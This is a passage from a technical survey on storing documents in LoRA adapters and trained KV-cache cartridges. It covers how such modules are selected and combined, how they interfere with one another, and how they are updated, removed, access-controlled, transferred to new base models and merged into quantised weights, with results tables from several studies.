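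Part of this advantage probably comes from more training on each number. The settings list 1,500 steps for every adapter, so each small adapter went through its share of the numbers about eight times as often as the large one went through the full set. Ten-digit numbers take many passes to learn, so training the large adapter for longer might have narrowed the gap.

Selecting the right adapter is harder in practice. On PaperQA, with one adapter for each of the 15 research papers, the software loaded the adapter for the paper whose vector was closest to the question's. The model then scored well below what it achieved with oracle selection, and even below its score with a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. A wrongly chosen adapter lacks the answer and may also interfere with what the base model could have worked out on its own.

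Three selection methods that match individual tokens to adapters did no better overall than ordinary vector search. On the QuALITY texts, they led to 34–36% correct answers, compared with 38% for vector search, though one of them beat vector search on NarrativeQA.

In case the closest adapter was the wrong one, the researchers loaded the three closest and combined them. TIES was the most robust method and brought the score back to about the level of the single large adapter. Averaging the matrices separately came close, despite its mathematical flaw. DARE did worse, probably because deleting changes at random also deletes facts. Plain addition failed badly, but with $1/\sqrt N$ scaling it did about as well as averaging, so the main problem was the size of the sum.

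Combining adapters can lower the score even when the right ones are selected. In another test, Back and colleagues removed selection errors by combining only adapters for the papers that the questions came from. The score fell steadily as they increased the number of adapters combined with TIES from one to five. Combining three adapters is therefore useful when the software can't reliably identify the one it needs, but loading a single adapter is better when it can.

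The same trade-off appeared with longer texts. For NarrativeQA and QuALITY, they trained a rank-4 adapter on each chunk of a text and compared these with one rank-16 adapter for the whole text:

| Set-up | NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B | NarrativeQA, Qwen3-8B | QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for the whole text | 27.1 | 25.8 | 42.4% | 44.1% |
| Closest chunk's adapter | 20.0 | 19.1 | 37.8% | 39.5% |
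| Three closest, combined with TIES | 22.4 | 21.2 | 42.4% | 46.3% |
| Full text in the prompt | 33.8 | 35.2 | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| Full text and three combined adapters | 38.8 | 37.2 | 69.2% | 76.3% |

(The NarrativeQA scores measure word overlap with reference answers.)

Chunk adapters did worst on NarrativeQA, where a question can depend on events far apart in the story. No chunk's adapter was trained on the whole plot. On QuALITY, where the evidence is more often in one place, three combined adapters matched or beat the single adapter.

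Adding the adapters to a prompt that already contained the full text improved three of the four scores. Some of the gain on NarrativeQA may come from the adapters teaching the model the expected style of answer. Using both also removes the main saving, because the model has to process the whole text again.

### Combining generated adapters before decoding

A hypernetwork offers another place to combine documents. Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE both turn a document into intermediate vectors and then decode these into the matrices *A* and *B*. Yang and colleagues combine the intermediate vectors instead of the finished matrices:

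1. The hypernetwork processes each document and stops before the decoding step.
2. The software averages the documents' vectors, position by position.
3. A small Transformer looks at all the documents' vectors together and computes a correction to the average. The order of the documents makes no difference.
4. The hypernetwork decodes the corrected average into one adapter of the usual rank.

Training changes only the small Transformer and uses sets of two to five SQuAD passages, each with a question. The target is the model's output when it uses only the adapter for the right passage.

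The tests used SQuAD passages that were not in the training set. One adapter had to answer questions about every passage in a set, and the scores measure word overlap with the reference answers:

| Method | Doc-to-LoRA, 2 passages | 5 | 10 | SHINE, 2 passages | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the adapters | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| True average | 24.1 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 44.3 | 29.2 | 24.7 |
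| True average, compressed to the original rank | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Averaging *A* and *B* separately | 41.2 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 44.7 | 29.5 | 23.7 |
| TIES | 43.7 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 19.4 |
| Averaging the intermediate vectors | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

With oracle selection, and therefore no combining at all, Doc-to-LoRA scored 66.8 and SHINE 56.8. (Another table in the paper gives Latent Merger 40.6 and 32.3 for five and ten passages with SHINE.)

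Adding SHINE adapters together destroyed the model's answers once five or more passages were combined, as one would expect from adapters so large and similar. The adapters from Doc-to-LoRA failed more gradually. Doc-to-LoRA's training includes stacking adapters for chunks of one text, but this evidently doesn't prepare it for stacking adapters for ten separate passages.

With Doc-to-LoRA, compressing the true average to the original rank raised the score for two passages from 24.1 to 48.5. This is hard to explain, because compression can only remove information. Something other than the quality of the average, perhaps the scaling of higher-rank adapters, may have affected the results for stacked adapters.

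Latent Merger scored highest in every column and led by the most with SHINE. Its lead was smaller on questions from web searches, which it had not been trained on, and with ten documents other methods did about as well. TIES did not stand out as it had for Back and colleagues. They used adapters from ordinary training, so the best method may depend on how the adapters are made.

Even the best method loses most of the stored detail as more passages are combined. With 50 passages, Doc-to-LoRA scored 13.0 and SHINE 21.5, while their base models scored 10.6 and 5.0 without any passage. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rank may be a bottleneck. With ten short passages, however, the problem is more likely to be keeping their facts apart than a shortage of raw capacity, since even small adapters can store many random bits.

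Most of these questions concerned a single passage. 2WikiMultihopQA was used to test questions that need facts from two documents, and a judge model graded the answers. Latent Merger trained on SQuAD got 36% right, the same as simply averaging the intermediate vectors. A version whose teacher had both documents in its prompt got 42%. Training on linked documents therefore helps, although 300 questions are too few to measure the gain very precisely.

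### Skills combine more easily than facts

Caccia and colleagues trained an adapter, which they called a knowledge extractor, to answer QuALITY's questions, and it scored far higher when combined with an adapter that held the text. One adapter contributed a skill and the other facts, so they were less likely to conflict than adapters for two annual reports.

Back and colleagues note that methods for combining task or skill adapters often learn a weight for each one. An operator can do that once for a fixed set of skills, but questions about documents need a different combination each time, which leaves no opportunity to learn the weights. Distortion also probably does less harm to a skill than to a fact. A model is still useful if it applies a method of calculation slightly less reliably, whereas even a small error in a revenue figure makes the answer wrong.

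### Placing cartridges side by side

The natural way to combine cartridges is to concatenate them, as if the model had read one document after another. Their keys and values stay as they are, and the attention formula divides each head's attention among them. Write $P_n(q)$ for the attention mass of cartridge *n* and $T(q)$ for that of the ordinary tokens. The share that cartridge *n* receives is

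$$\lambda_n(q)=\frac{P_n(q)}{T(q)+\sum_{m=1}^{N}P_m(q)}$$

All the attention shares still add up to one, so cartridges can't overshoot the way added adapters do, but each cartridge reduces the share left for the others. In the earlier example, a question about AMD gave the AMD cartridge a mass of 8 and the ordinary tokens a mass of 2, so the cartridge's share was 80%. If the software loads 19 more cartridges and each has a mass of 2 for this question, the AMD cartridge's share falls to 8/48, or 17%, and the 19 irrelevant cartridges together receive 79%.

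Ordinary self-study does nothing to prevent this, since its loss has no term for questions about anything but the cartridge's own document.

Loading several cartridges also changes positions. The software usually gives each cartridge the next free block of positions and puts the question after the last block. With eight cartridges of 2,048 entries, the question starts at position 16,385 instead of 2,049. How much harm this does is unknown, but Laguna and colleagues tried a far larger shift, and it removed most of a cartridge's benefit.

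Concatenating cartridges also repeats the attention sink, the frozen start token at the beginning of each cartridge. Eight concatenated cartridges therefore have eight sinks instead of the one in a normal prompt. This difference is easier to correct than the previous one.

### From two cartridges to twenty

In the original cartridges paper, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained cartridges separately on the annual reports of AMD, Pepsi, American Express and Boeing, in sizes from 512 to 4,096 entries. At each size they concatenated all six pairs and asked questions that needed information from both reports. Llama-3.2-3B gave coherent answers and assigned a higher probability to the reference answers than with only one of the two cartridges. It also did better than with the reports' text truncated to fit the context window.

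This shows that a model can use two separately trained cartridges at once. But it gives little evidence of what is lost by combining them, because both alternatives lacked part of the information. One had no access to the second report, and the other was missing much of it, since two reports of about 100,000 tokens each don't fit into a 128,000-token window. The test also used the same lenient score as for QASPER.

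Hardalov and colleagues write that no one had explicitly tested composing cartridges, but they overlook this experiment. Their own test was far harder, though. They trained a cartridge for each of 20 fictional patients, loaded all 20 together and asked multiple-choice questions, each about one patient. Accuracy fell to 26.0%, below the 37.5% the model scored with no records.

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, filled in part of the range between two and twenty. He used patient records from the same benchmark and measured the loss with and without the extra start tokens:

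| Cartridges loaded | Base model | Entries in each | Right cartridge alone | All loaded | All loaded, extra start tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 2,048 | 60.0% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| 4 | Llama-3.1-8B | 2,048 | 60.0% | 43.1% | 49.4% |
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 2,048 | 60.0% | 33.8% | 47.5% |
| 20 | Qwen3-8B | about 585 | 73.6% | 26.0% | – |

(The last row is the result of Hardalov and colleagues.)

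Accuracy fell by 3.75 points with two cartridges, 16.9 with four and 26.25 with eight. The test had only 160 questions, so the drop with two could be due to chance. With eight, accuracy was barely above the model's 32.5% without any cartridge.

Removing the extra start tokens recovered 13.75 of the 26.25 points, about half. Shepard also tested whether deleting entries helps in general, and found that removing an ordinary entry from each cartridge changed nothing. Removing every start token, including the first, made the model choose the same option for all 160 questions. An operator who concatenates cartridges should therefore keep exactly one start token, which adds no overhead.

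The other half of the loss seems to come from interference between the documents' contents. Each question concerned a single patient, so the model only had to find the right cartridge and never had to link facts from different ones.

These findings are compatible. Two cartridges can work together with a loss too small to detect in these tests, and the loss grows as more are added. It is unclear how much start tokens contributed to the collapse at twenty cartridges, because Hardalov and colleagues concatenated theirs without removing any special tokens. They also used a different base model and compressed the records much more heavily, so the last row of the table isn't directly comparable with the others.

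Questions that link facts across documents could be harder still. Shepard notes that the example questions from Eyuboglu and colleagues mostly ask for parallel facts, one from each report. Comparing AMD's revenue growth with Pepsi's also takes one fact from each report. A linked question might ask for the revenue of whichever company supplies a part named in Boeing's report. The model would then need information from one cartridge to know what to look for in the other.

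Shepard's tests with untrained KV caches suggest that computing caches separately weakens such links. He used invented records of people and projects. For questions that combined two facts, a cache gave 95% of its benefit only if the model had 82–92% of the text in view while computing it. For single facts, 34–58% was enough where he could measure it. When he assembled a cache from pieces that the model had processed separately, accuracy dropped by 48.5 to 79.5 points. Nobody has run the same test on Cartridges, so they might do better or worse.

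### Training cartridges to share the context

Hardalov and colleagues fixed most of the interference by training the cartridges together. Their method, mixed-visibility training, changes what the student can see during self-study. For three quarters of the conversations, it has only the cartridge for the document in question. For the rest, the software adds a random number of other cartridges as distractors:

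$$\tilde Z=\begin{cases}Z^{*}&\text{with probability }0.75\\ Z^{*}\cup S&\text{with probability }0.25\end{cases}$$

Here $Z^{*}$ is the relevant cartridge and *S* is the random set of distractors. The teacher still has only the relevant text in its prompt, so any effect of the distractors on the answer raises the loss. The gradient reaches all the visible cartridges, so the relevant one can learn to attract more attention from questions about its document, and the others can learn to attract less.

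On the patient records, the results depended on how many cartridges the model had seen together:

| Training | Right cartridge alone | All 20 loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 73.6% | 26.0% |
| Together, with up to 10 visible | 78.9% | 56.4% |
| Together, with up to 20 visible | 79.0% | 77.8% |

Cartridges trained with up to 20 in view lost only 1.2 points when all 20 were loaded. They also did better alone than cartridges trained separately. Giving the model full records as text caused a larger drop with half as many patients, from 87.4% with only the right patient's records to 65.5% with the records of ten patients.

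Shuffling the cartridges made no difference, which suggests that their exact positions matter little after this training. With random subsets loaded, accuracy was 78–87% when the relevant patient's cartridge was included and 27–31% when it was missing. Each cartridge had therefore kept its own document's facts, even though they were all trained together.

Larger collections don't fit into a processor's memory during training. On Qwen3-8B, training 500,000 entries at once would need 274 GiB. The software therefore keeps 20 cartridges on the processor and the others in ordinary memory or on disk. Every ten steps it replaces half of the 20, starting with the cartridges that have trained least. A newly loaded cartridge gets a low learning rate for its first 20 steps, because its early updates could otherwise be too large. The researchers used this method to train cartridges for collections of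 several hundred documents.

A simpler alternative is to train one large cartridge on the whole collection, so that there is nothing to combine. It did worse. With 20,000 entries, it scored 70.5% on the patient records, while the 20 separate cartridges scored 77.8% with about 11,900 entries in total. For 380 company-report excerpts, a single cartridge with 20,000 entries got 14.1% of the calculations right. Separate cartridges got 45.0% at a similar total size, but this comparison favours them because the test always loaded the right one. (One cartridge can also take in new documents over time, which raises the different problem of forgetting the old ones.)

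Training modules together makes them less independent. A company could no longer buy cartridges for AMD's and Pepsi's reports from different suppliers and expect them to work together in a large set. Hardalov and colleagues didn't test whether a cartridge trained later and separately can be added to the group without harm.

### A weaker version that gave no protection

Shepard tried a related method and found no measurable benefit. For each cartridge, 30% of the self-study conversations were about other patients' records, drawn from two patients in one version and seven in the other. With eight cartridges loaded, both versions fell 22.5 points to 37.5%, too close to the score without any cartridge to tell the difference. Neither version gave much protection, so the result can't show whether more variety in the other records helps.

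Shepard used a share of mixed training similar to the 25% used by Hardalov and colleagues, but with different content. He describes conversations based on other texts and doesn't mention loading other cartridges during training. If none were loaded, his cartridges were never trained with others competing for attention, and may instead have been trained partly on facts about the wrong patients.

The experiments also differ in the number of cartridges, the base model and the compression ratio, so it isn't certain that this explains the outcome. Shepard proposes testing 16 to 20 cartridges next. Running full mixed-visibility training on his Llama cartridges would be just as useful. Until someone does that, the evidence that joint training prevents interference comes from only one research group and one base model.

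### Choosing cartridges by search

Loading hundreds of cartridges for every question is impractical, even if they work well together. Hardalov and colleagues therefore combine cartridges with ordinary retrieval. The software retrieves text chunks as in RAG, but instead of putting them in the prompt, it loads the cartridges of the documents they came from. Chunks from the same document share a cartridge, so ten chunks of patient records required only 4.4 cartridges on average.

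Each cartridge represents a whole document. If the search finds a page of figures but misses the page that gives their unit, the model may still get the unit from the cartridge. If the search supplied text chunks instead, the model would not have the unit.

This worked best on the patient records. Ordinary RAG had its best score, 75.4%, with ten chunks of about 1,000 tokens each in the prompt, or 9,860 tokens in total. Cartridges at a compression ratio of 20 matched that score with 2,673 entries, 3.7 times fewer. At a ratio of 100, they scored 76.5% with 566 entries. On the stories and articles of QuALITY, cartridges scored 75.3% with 2,635 entries, while RAG scored 73.9% with 4,754 tokens.

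Cartridges did less well on the other two collections. On IBM's support notes, RAG with text scored 73.2% and cartridges 71.0%, although cartridges were ahead with up to five retrieved chunks. The researchers suggest that these questions often need an exact passage from the original, which text chunks supply word for word. According to the paper's conclusion, text also did better on company reports, so the claim in its summary that cartridges match or exceed conventional RAG is too generous.

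The company-report results also show interference between cartridges that had been trained together. At a compression ratio of 2, the model got 62.7% of the calculations right with oracle selection, 52.8% with the cartridges for five retrieved chunks and 50.7% with those for ten. The search included the right report in its first five documents for 92% of the questions and in its first ten for 96%. If missing reports were the only problem, accuracy should have been about 58% with five chunks and 60% with ten. Interference therefore seems to lower accuracy by about 5 percentage points with five chunks and almost 10 with ten.

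Hardalov and colleagues suspect that several reports together are packed too densely with figures for the model to handle. Training used at most ten distractors at a time, and raising this limit might help. For now, an operator with a collection of annual reports should load as few cartridges as the search allows, or use text for questions that need exact figures.

Better selection would reduce the number of cartridges needed at once. The present method selects cartridges by comparing the question with the documents' text, so the operator must maintain a text index alongside the cartridges. Hardalov and colleagues propose training a search model to match questions to cartridges directly, and grouping related documents, such as a company's quarterly reports, into one cartridge. The search would then only have to find the right company, and a question about growth from one quarter to the next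 would need a single cartridge. They have tested neither idea, and quarterly reports are similar enough that a model using a grouped cartridge could confuse one quarter's figures with another's.

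## Updating, correcting and removing stored knowledge

Suppose AMD were to restate its 2022 revenue a few months after an operator trained a module on its annual report. With RAG, the operator would replace the passage containing the old figure. A module has no such passage, because training spreads the figure across many trained values that also encode other facts. The operator can instead rebuild the module, add a correction alongside it, or remove the module.

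Training a second adapter to overwrite the figure would be risky. When Zhang and colleagues changed facts with LoRA, about 36% of the model's previously correct answers about connected facts became wrong. An untrained KV cache is also hard to patch. Above the first layer, each token's keys and values depend on all the text before it, so an edit on page 3 changes the entries for every later page. The repair therefore has to extend beyond the edited words (*Contiguity, Not Importance*, 2026).

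### Rebuilding a cartridge

A fresh build from the corrected report is the safest option, but it costs as much as the first one. Shepard tested a cheaper method, the warm start, in which training continues from the existing cartridge. He began with a cartridge for one patient record and added one more record in each of 13 updates, keeping the length at 2,048 entries. In some versions, the software also mixed in old self-study conversations about the earlier records, which is called replay. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 280 questions, 20 for each of the 14 records:

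| Method | Accuracy after 13 updates | GPU-hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 35.0% | – |
| Warm start, no replay | 37.5% | 0.34 |
| Warm start, half of the old conversations | 51.8% | 2.62 |
| Warm start, all of the old conversations | 52.5% | 5.35 |
| Fresh build on all records | 46.4% | 5.03 |

Without replay, the gain after 13 updates was so small that it could be due to chance. After four updates, however, the versions with and without replay were indistinguishable, so an operator who tried only a few updates could wrongly conclude that replay was unnecessary.

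Replaying half of the earlier records did about as well as replaying all of them, at about half the cost of a fresh build. Shepard didn't test smaller shares, and he ran each version only once. The replay versions' lead over the fresh build is too small to be reliable with 280 questions. If the lead is real, he suspects it comes from repeated training on the earlier records.

Shepard's updates added new records and did not contradict old ones. If AMD restates its revenue, the replayed conversations will still contain the old figure, so the operator has to replace those conversations. Searching for "23.6" would miss many of them, because self-study conversations also contain growth rates and margins calculated from the revenue.

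Keeping documents in separate modules limits how much an operator has to rebuild. Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, tested this with a year of news articles and Falcon-7B. When they trained one adapter on each month in turn, the model soon got worse at predicting the first month's articles. Retraining the adapter on all the months so far worked better, but the articles increasingly competed for its fixed capacity. With one adapter per month, performance on the first month stayed constant because later training never touched its adapter. (The test always loaded the right adapter. Questions that need several modules bring back the problem of interference.)

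### Putting a correction beside the old module

Between rebuilds, an operator could leave the module alone and add a sentence with the new figure. Shepard's main tests of this idea used outdated text and saved KV caches, not trained cartridges. Each text had about 6,000 tokens on invented people and projects, including one outdated fact. It came with 1 to 512 one-sentence updates, one of which corrected that fact, while any others revised different facts.

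Most of the questions were two-hop, meaning their answers depended on two facts. For example, one page of an annual report might list the head of a division, and another page might list where that person works. If someone asks where the division's head works, a correction that names a new head helps only if the model also looks up the new person's office.

Shepard kept only the questions that the model answered correctly from the corrected text and wrongly from the old one. A useless correction would therefore score 0% and a perfect one 100%:

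| How the updates reached the model | 1 update | 512 updates |
|---|---|---|
| All pasted beside the old text | 34.1% | 9.0% |
| Only the newest for each fact, pasted | 34.1% | 22.0% |
| Only those ranked highest by a search, pasted | 34.1% | 23.5% |
| Added to the saved cache, computed with the old text in view | 33.7% | 1.6% |
| Added to the saved cache, computed alone | 3.1% | 3.5% |

Even a single correction failed about two thirds of the time, whether the model read it as text or from the cache. The drop in accuracy at 512 updates came mostly from the updates' content rather than their length. Accuracy fell much less when Shepard replaced the irrelevant updates with equally long sentences that revised nothing. Better search would not have helped, since the search already ranked the right correction first.

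Accuracy was higher on questions that needed only one fact. The best method answered about 63% of them correctly with one update and about 80% with 32, but more updates didn't help further. Shepard could not tell whether the extra updates helped because of their content or only because of their length. An analyst who only wants AMD's restated revenue is asking this easier kind of question, but the model still ignored or misread the correction in at least a fifth of cases.

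### Corrections that name the question

The wording of a correction mattered far more than how it reached the model. Shepard gave the model one correction at a time and varied only its form. The model used a bare statement of the revised fact 44% of the time, and a labelled value that didn't mention the question 11% of the time. It used the correction 93% of the time when the correction named the question it answered, for example, "On the question of what AMD's net revenue was in 2022, the current figure is…". In a smaller check, Qwen3-8B used a realistic correction 58% of the time, and naming the question raised that to 94%.

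False corrections work almost as well. When Shepard paired the right question with a wrong value of a plausible type, the model adopted the value in 87.7% of cases, compared with 0.9% without an update. The model evidently follows a correction without checking it. Anyone who can write to an operator's list of corrections can therefore plant a false revenue figure, so writing to that list should require the same permission as editing the report itself.

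Naming the question also requires knowing what users will ask. Shepard suggests the model could write likely questions for each update when it arrives. He has not tested this, and attaching a question to the wrong update would do harm.

Shepard tested trained cartridges only with corrections that name the question, using patient records in which some facts had since changed. In the main run, accuracy on these facts rose from 10.5% to 65.5%, and gains across cartridges and saved caches ranged from 45 to 64.5 points. Cartridges therefore don't seem to resist such corrections more than ordinary caches do. He did not test cartridges with ordinarily worded corrections, hundreds of competing revisions or false values. A correction that names the question is a reasonable stopgap for a restated revenue figure until the operator rebuilds the cartridge.

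### When removing a module removes the knowledge

Detaching a module restores the base model exactly, but it removes the knowledge only if that knowledge isn't stored anywhere else. AMD's report is public, so a base model trained after its publication may output the revenue figure without any module. The contents of a private contract are less likely to be in the base model, but the operator still has to delete the self-study conversations, any text index used to select modules and any adapter made by combining the deleted one with others.

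Sometimes a model can work out a deleted fact from related ones. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examined models that look facts up in an external database. After the researchers deleted a fact, the models still answered some questions about it correctly. Almost all of these answers came from related database entries, not from the models' weights. Similarly, if the module for AMD's annual report were removed, a model that still had modules for all four quarters could work out the year's revenue from them.

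Detaching a module trained on several documents removes all of them, so to remove only one, the operator has to retrain the module without it. Fleshman and colleagues limited the amount of retraining by training a separate adapter for each of 21 websites. Retraining a single adapter was up to 80 times more efficient than retraining on the whole collection.

They tested removal by giving the model the first half of a document and measuring its perplexity on the second half. They also compared users who were allowed to load the relevant adapter with users who were not. Lower perplexity means better predictions:

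| Base model | Before removal | After removal | User with access | User without access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 13.4 | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 25.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 15.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 |

After removal, the models were much worse at predicting the documents. Removal is guaranteed because the new adapter was never trained on the removed text. The guarantee doesn't cover the base models, which may have been trained on these public web pages.

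Removing a module can also damage the ones that remain if they were trained together. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) gave each user of a simulated robot a small LoRA adapter. Each adapter was trained only during its user's sessions, but the other users' adapters were active at the time. Deleting one adapter cut the robot's success rate on an arm task to 2%, because the adapters depended on one another. Another method used a single network and removed a user's corrections by training the network to fit them worse. Success then fell from 76% to 54%, because nothing in the method limited how much it removed.

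These were small control networks, and jointly trained cartridges seem to handle removal better. When Hardalov and colleagues left out a patient's cartridge, the model did no better on questions about that patient than with no records at all, while the other cartridges still worked. However, the test used multiple-choice questions, which could miss faint traces of the patient's records. Joint training lets conversations about one document change the other documents' cartridges, so only separate training can guarantee that deleting a module removes everything learned from its document.

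### Giving different users different modules

Separate modules also let an operator control who can use which knowledge. Fleshman and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and someone in the finance office both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The software can load an adapter trained on patient records for the cardiologist, but exclude it for the finance office and load one trained on payroll and supply costs instead. The software checks access outside the model, so a cleverly worded prompt can't bypass the check.

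In the tests, the software picked the right adapter for users with full access only 69–81% of the time. Users without access got the next most similar adapter instead of the base model alone, so interference from an irrelevant adapter may explain part of the high perplexity measured for them.

Several later systems build on this idea:

- *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) trains some adapters on the original data and others on masked or deliberately blurred versions, then uses keys to decide which ones to load for each request. It recommends training them separately, which makes them easier to isolate and audit.
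- *PermDoRA* (2026) trains one adapter per subject area and, for users with access to several areas, merges only the permitted adapters.
- *SEQR* (2025) selects the adapter that responds most strongly to a prompt. This avoids training a selection model on data from all the groups, which would mix the very data that the operator wants to keep apart.

*Permit* (2026) objects that maintaining separate modules becomes a burden as roles and permission levels multiply. Suppose a company has confidential files for its finance, legal and sales departments. Three modules are enough if staff with wider access can load several at once, but then the modules may interfere with each other. Training one module for every possible combination avoids the interference but requires seven modules for three departments and 1,023 for ten.

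### Replacing the base model

A new base model can make all of an operator's modules obsolete at once. Apple replaced its on-device model at least three times in about a year, up to June 2026, according to Chen and colleagues. It issued separate adapter training toolkits for different ranges of operating-system versions. In Apple's forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer who asked about the next version was told that the company no longer supports adapters as of OS 27. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ReLoRA* that a provider with 2,000 adapters, each taking four GPU-hours to train, would need 8,000 GPU-hours to retrain them all.

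Xu and colleagues sought to reuse old adapters after the base model changes. They continued training Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of text in turn, then attached an adapter made for the original version. It worked less well than before but still better than no adapter. Their method therefore combines the old adapter with a compact version of the change in the base model's weights, and searches for the best strength for each. When sorting newsgroup posts by topic, accuracy was 35.6% with both at full strength and 77.2% with the best strengths, which nearly doubled the old adapter's strength. The method then trains the adapter further, at first keeping it close to this starting point. Adapters reached the required quality up to 8.9 times sooner than with the comparison methods.

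Chen and colleagues had less success reusing old weights. After an update to Qwen3-4B that kept its architecture, their method was 5.1 points less accurate when it started from the copied adapter than when it started from a general adapter for the same task. They had copied the adapter at its original strength, and the update had changed how the model represents token positions. Old weights probably help most when the base model has changed little and the operator can tune their strength.

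Converting weights between models with different designs is harder still. Chen and colleagues tried a published conversion method between two Phi models. With the converted adapter, the new model tagged 8.9% of films correctly, compared with 26.3% without any adapter. Their own method uses the old model and its adapter as a teacher. It compares only the probabilities of the 15 tags, so the two models can have different vocabularies. For a 4B model, this method took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery.

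The method worked best when the phone still had the film descriptions from the original training. Public or newly generated descriptions generally lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.1 points. For an annual report, the equivalent would be questions covering every figure. The new adapter would inherit any errors in the old one, which retraining on the report itself avoids. After such a transfer, a request to delete a document must cover the new adapter as well as the old one.

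### Moving caches to a new model

The evidence on KV caches comes mainly from ordinary caches, not trained cartridges. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, gave updated models the caches that their predecessors had computed. Each pair had the same architecture and size. The models had to look up single values in a long list of records, with these results at 32,000 tokens:

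| Update | New model with its own cache | New model with the old cache |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 → GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash → Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash → Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B → Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 13.0% |

Old caches worked for three of the four updates, but an operator can't assume that an old cache will work after an update. The average score can stay the same or rise even when some answers get worse. With the older cache, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 lost 13 of its 49 correct answers but corrected 24 wrong ones. The same model scored 3 and 7 points lower on two sets of questions that combine facts from several documents.

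A trained cartridge may transfer less well than these caches. Its entries usually start as an ordinary cache of some text, but training changes them to suit one model. Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*. They trained translator networks to convert one model's cache into a shared format and from there into another model's cache. The translators could also transfer soft prompts, the trained input vectors used in prompt tuning. A transferred soft prompt did much better than a random one and nearly as well as one trained directly on the new model.

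However, those models had only 100 to 400 million parameters, and each soft prompt replaced a short instruction. Translating a cartridge for AMD's report would have to preserve thousands of exact figures. Until someone shows that this works, the operator should keep the report and train a new cartridge. The operator can reuse the old self-study questions, but the new model should write its own answers, since training requires that model's probabilities.

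## Merging a module into the base model's weights

Merging writes a module's effect permanently into the base model's weights, so the operator no longer has to load or select anything. Merging a LoRA adapter takes one addition per weight matrix. A cartridge cannot be added to the weights this way, and the nearest substitute is to train the base model to answer as if the cartridge were loaded.

### Adding an adapter to the weights

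An adapter merges exactly because matrix multiplication is distributive:

$$(W+\gamma BA)\,x=Wx+\gamma B(Ax)$$

The right side is the two-path calculation with the adapter attached. The left side is a single multiplication by a matrix that the operator computes once and stores. For example, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad \gamma=\tfrac12$$

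The correction γ*BA* has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1), so the merged matrix has the rows (2.5, 0.5) and (1, 2). For the input (4, 2), the frozen matrix *W* gives (10, 6) and the adapter adds (1, 2), for a total of (11, 8). The merged matrix gives the same result directly. Subtracting γ*BA* from the merged matrix restores *W*.

Merging an adapter into the base model's weights makes the model run faster. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that prefill took 5.6% longer and decoding 24% longer with the adapter on a separate path than with it merged. They measured this in one run at one batch size, so the delay could be quite different on another server.

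After merging, the operator can no longer switch easily between customers, because each one needs a full copy of the model, as with full fine-tuning. Anyone who can use a merged model can also ask it about the merged document, so the operator can no longer load the module only for certain users. Merging also affects every other module, because an adapter or cartridge made for the original weights now runs on slightly different ones, as it would after an update to the base model.

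### Rounding and quantised models

The equation holds only in exact arithmetic. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If the adapter changes such a weight by 0.00005, the sum rounds back to the old weight and that part of the correction is lost. Smaller weights have finer spacing, so a 16-bit merge should still keep most of the correction.

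Rounding can also prevent subtraction from restoring the original weights exactly. If a weight of 0.0001 receives a correction of about 0.02, the sum rounds to the nearest number the format can represent, and subtracting the correction leaves about 0.00012. An operator who may need the exact original should keep a copy of it.

Merging is much riskier with a quantised model, whose weights use fewer bits to save memory. In the 4-bit format NVFP4, each weight is one of 15 values (0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6) multiplied by a scale shared with 15 neighbours. With a scale of 0.01, a weight can be 0.02 or 0.03 but nothing in between. If an adapter adds 0.004 to a weight of 0.02, the result rounds back to 0.02 and the change is lost.

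Li and colleagues found that rounding the weights after a merge can erase most of what an adapter has learned. When they merged an adapter into a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B and rounded the result back to 4 bits, accuracy at sorting bank customers' requests by intent fell from 93.0% to 55.6%. The largest loss across several tasks and rounding methods was 39 percentage points.

Applying the same rounding at every training step reduced the loss to at most 0.2 points, because the adapter learns corrections that remain after rounding. The merging software must use the same rounding rule; merging with even a similar rule lost about a point. Li and colleagues propose training only the shared scales and leaving the 4-bit values unchanged. The merge writes the trained scales into the model, and restoring the old scales undoes it exactly. The older *QA-LoRA* (2023) puts the correction into the offset that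 some integer formats give each group of weights, but NVFP4 has no offsets.

These tests covered classification and writing database queries, but not recall of stored figures. Recall of exact figures is unlikely to survive rounding any better, so an operator with a 4-bit model should either train the adapter for merging from the start or keep it separate.

### Merging several adapters at once

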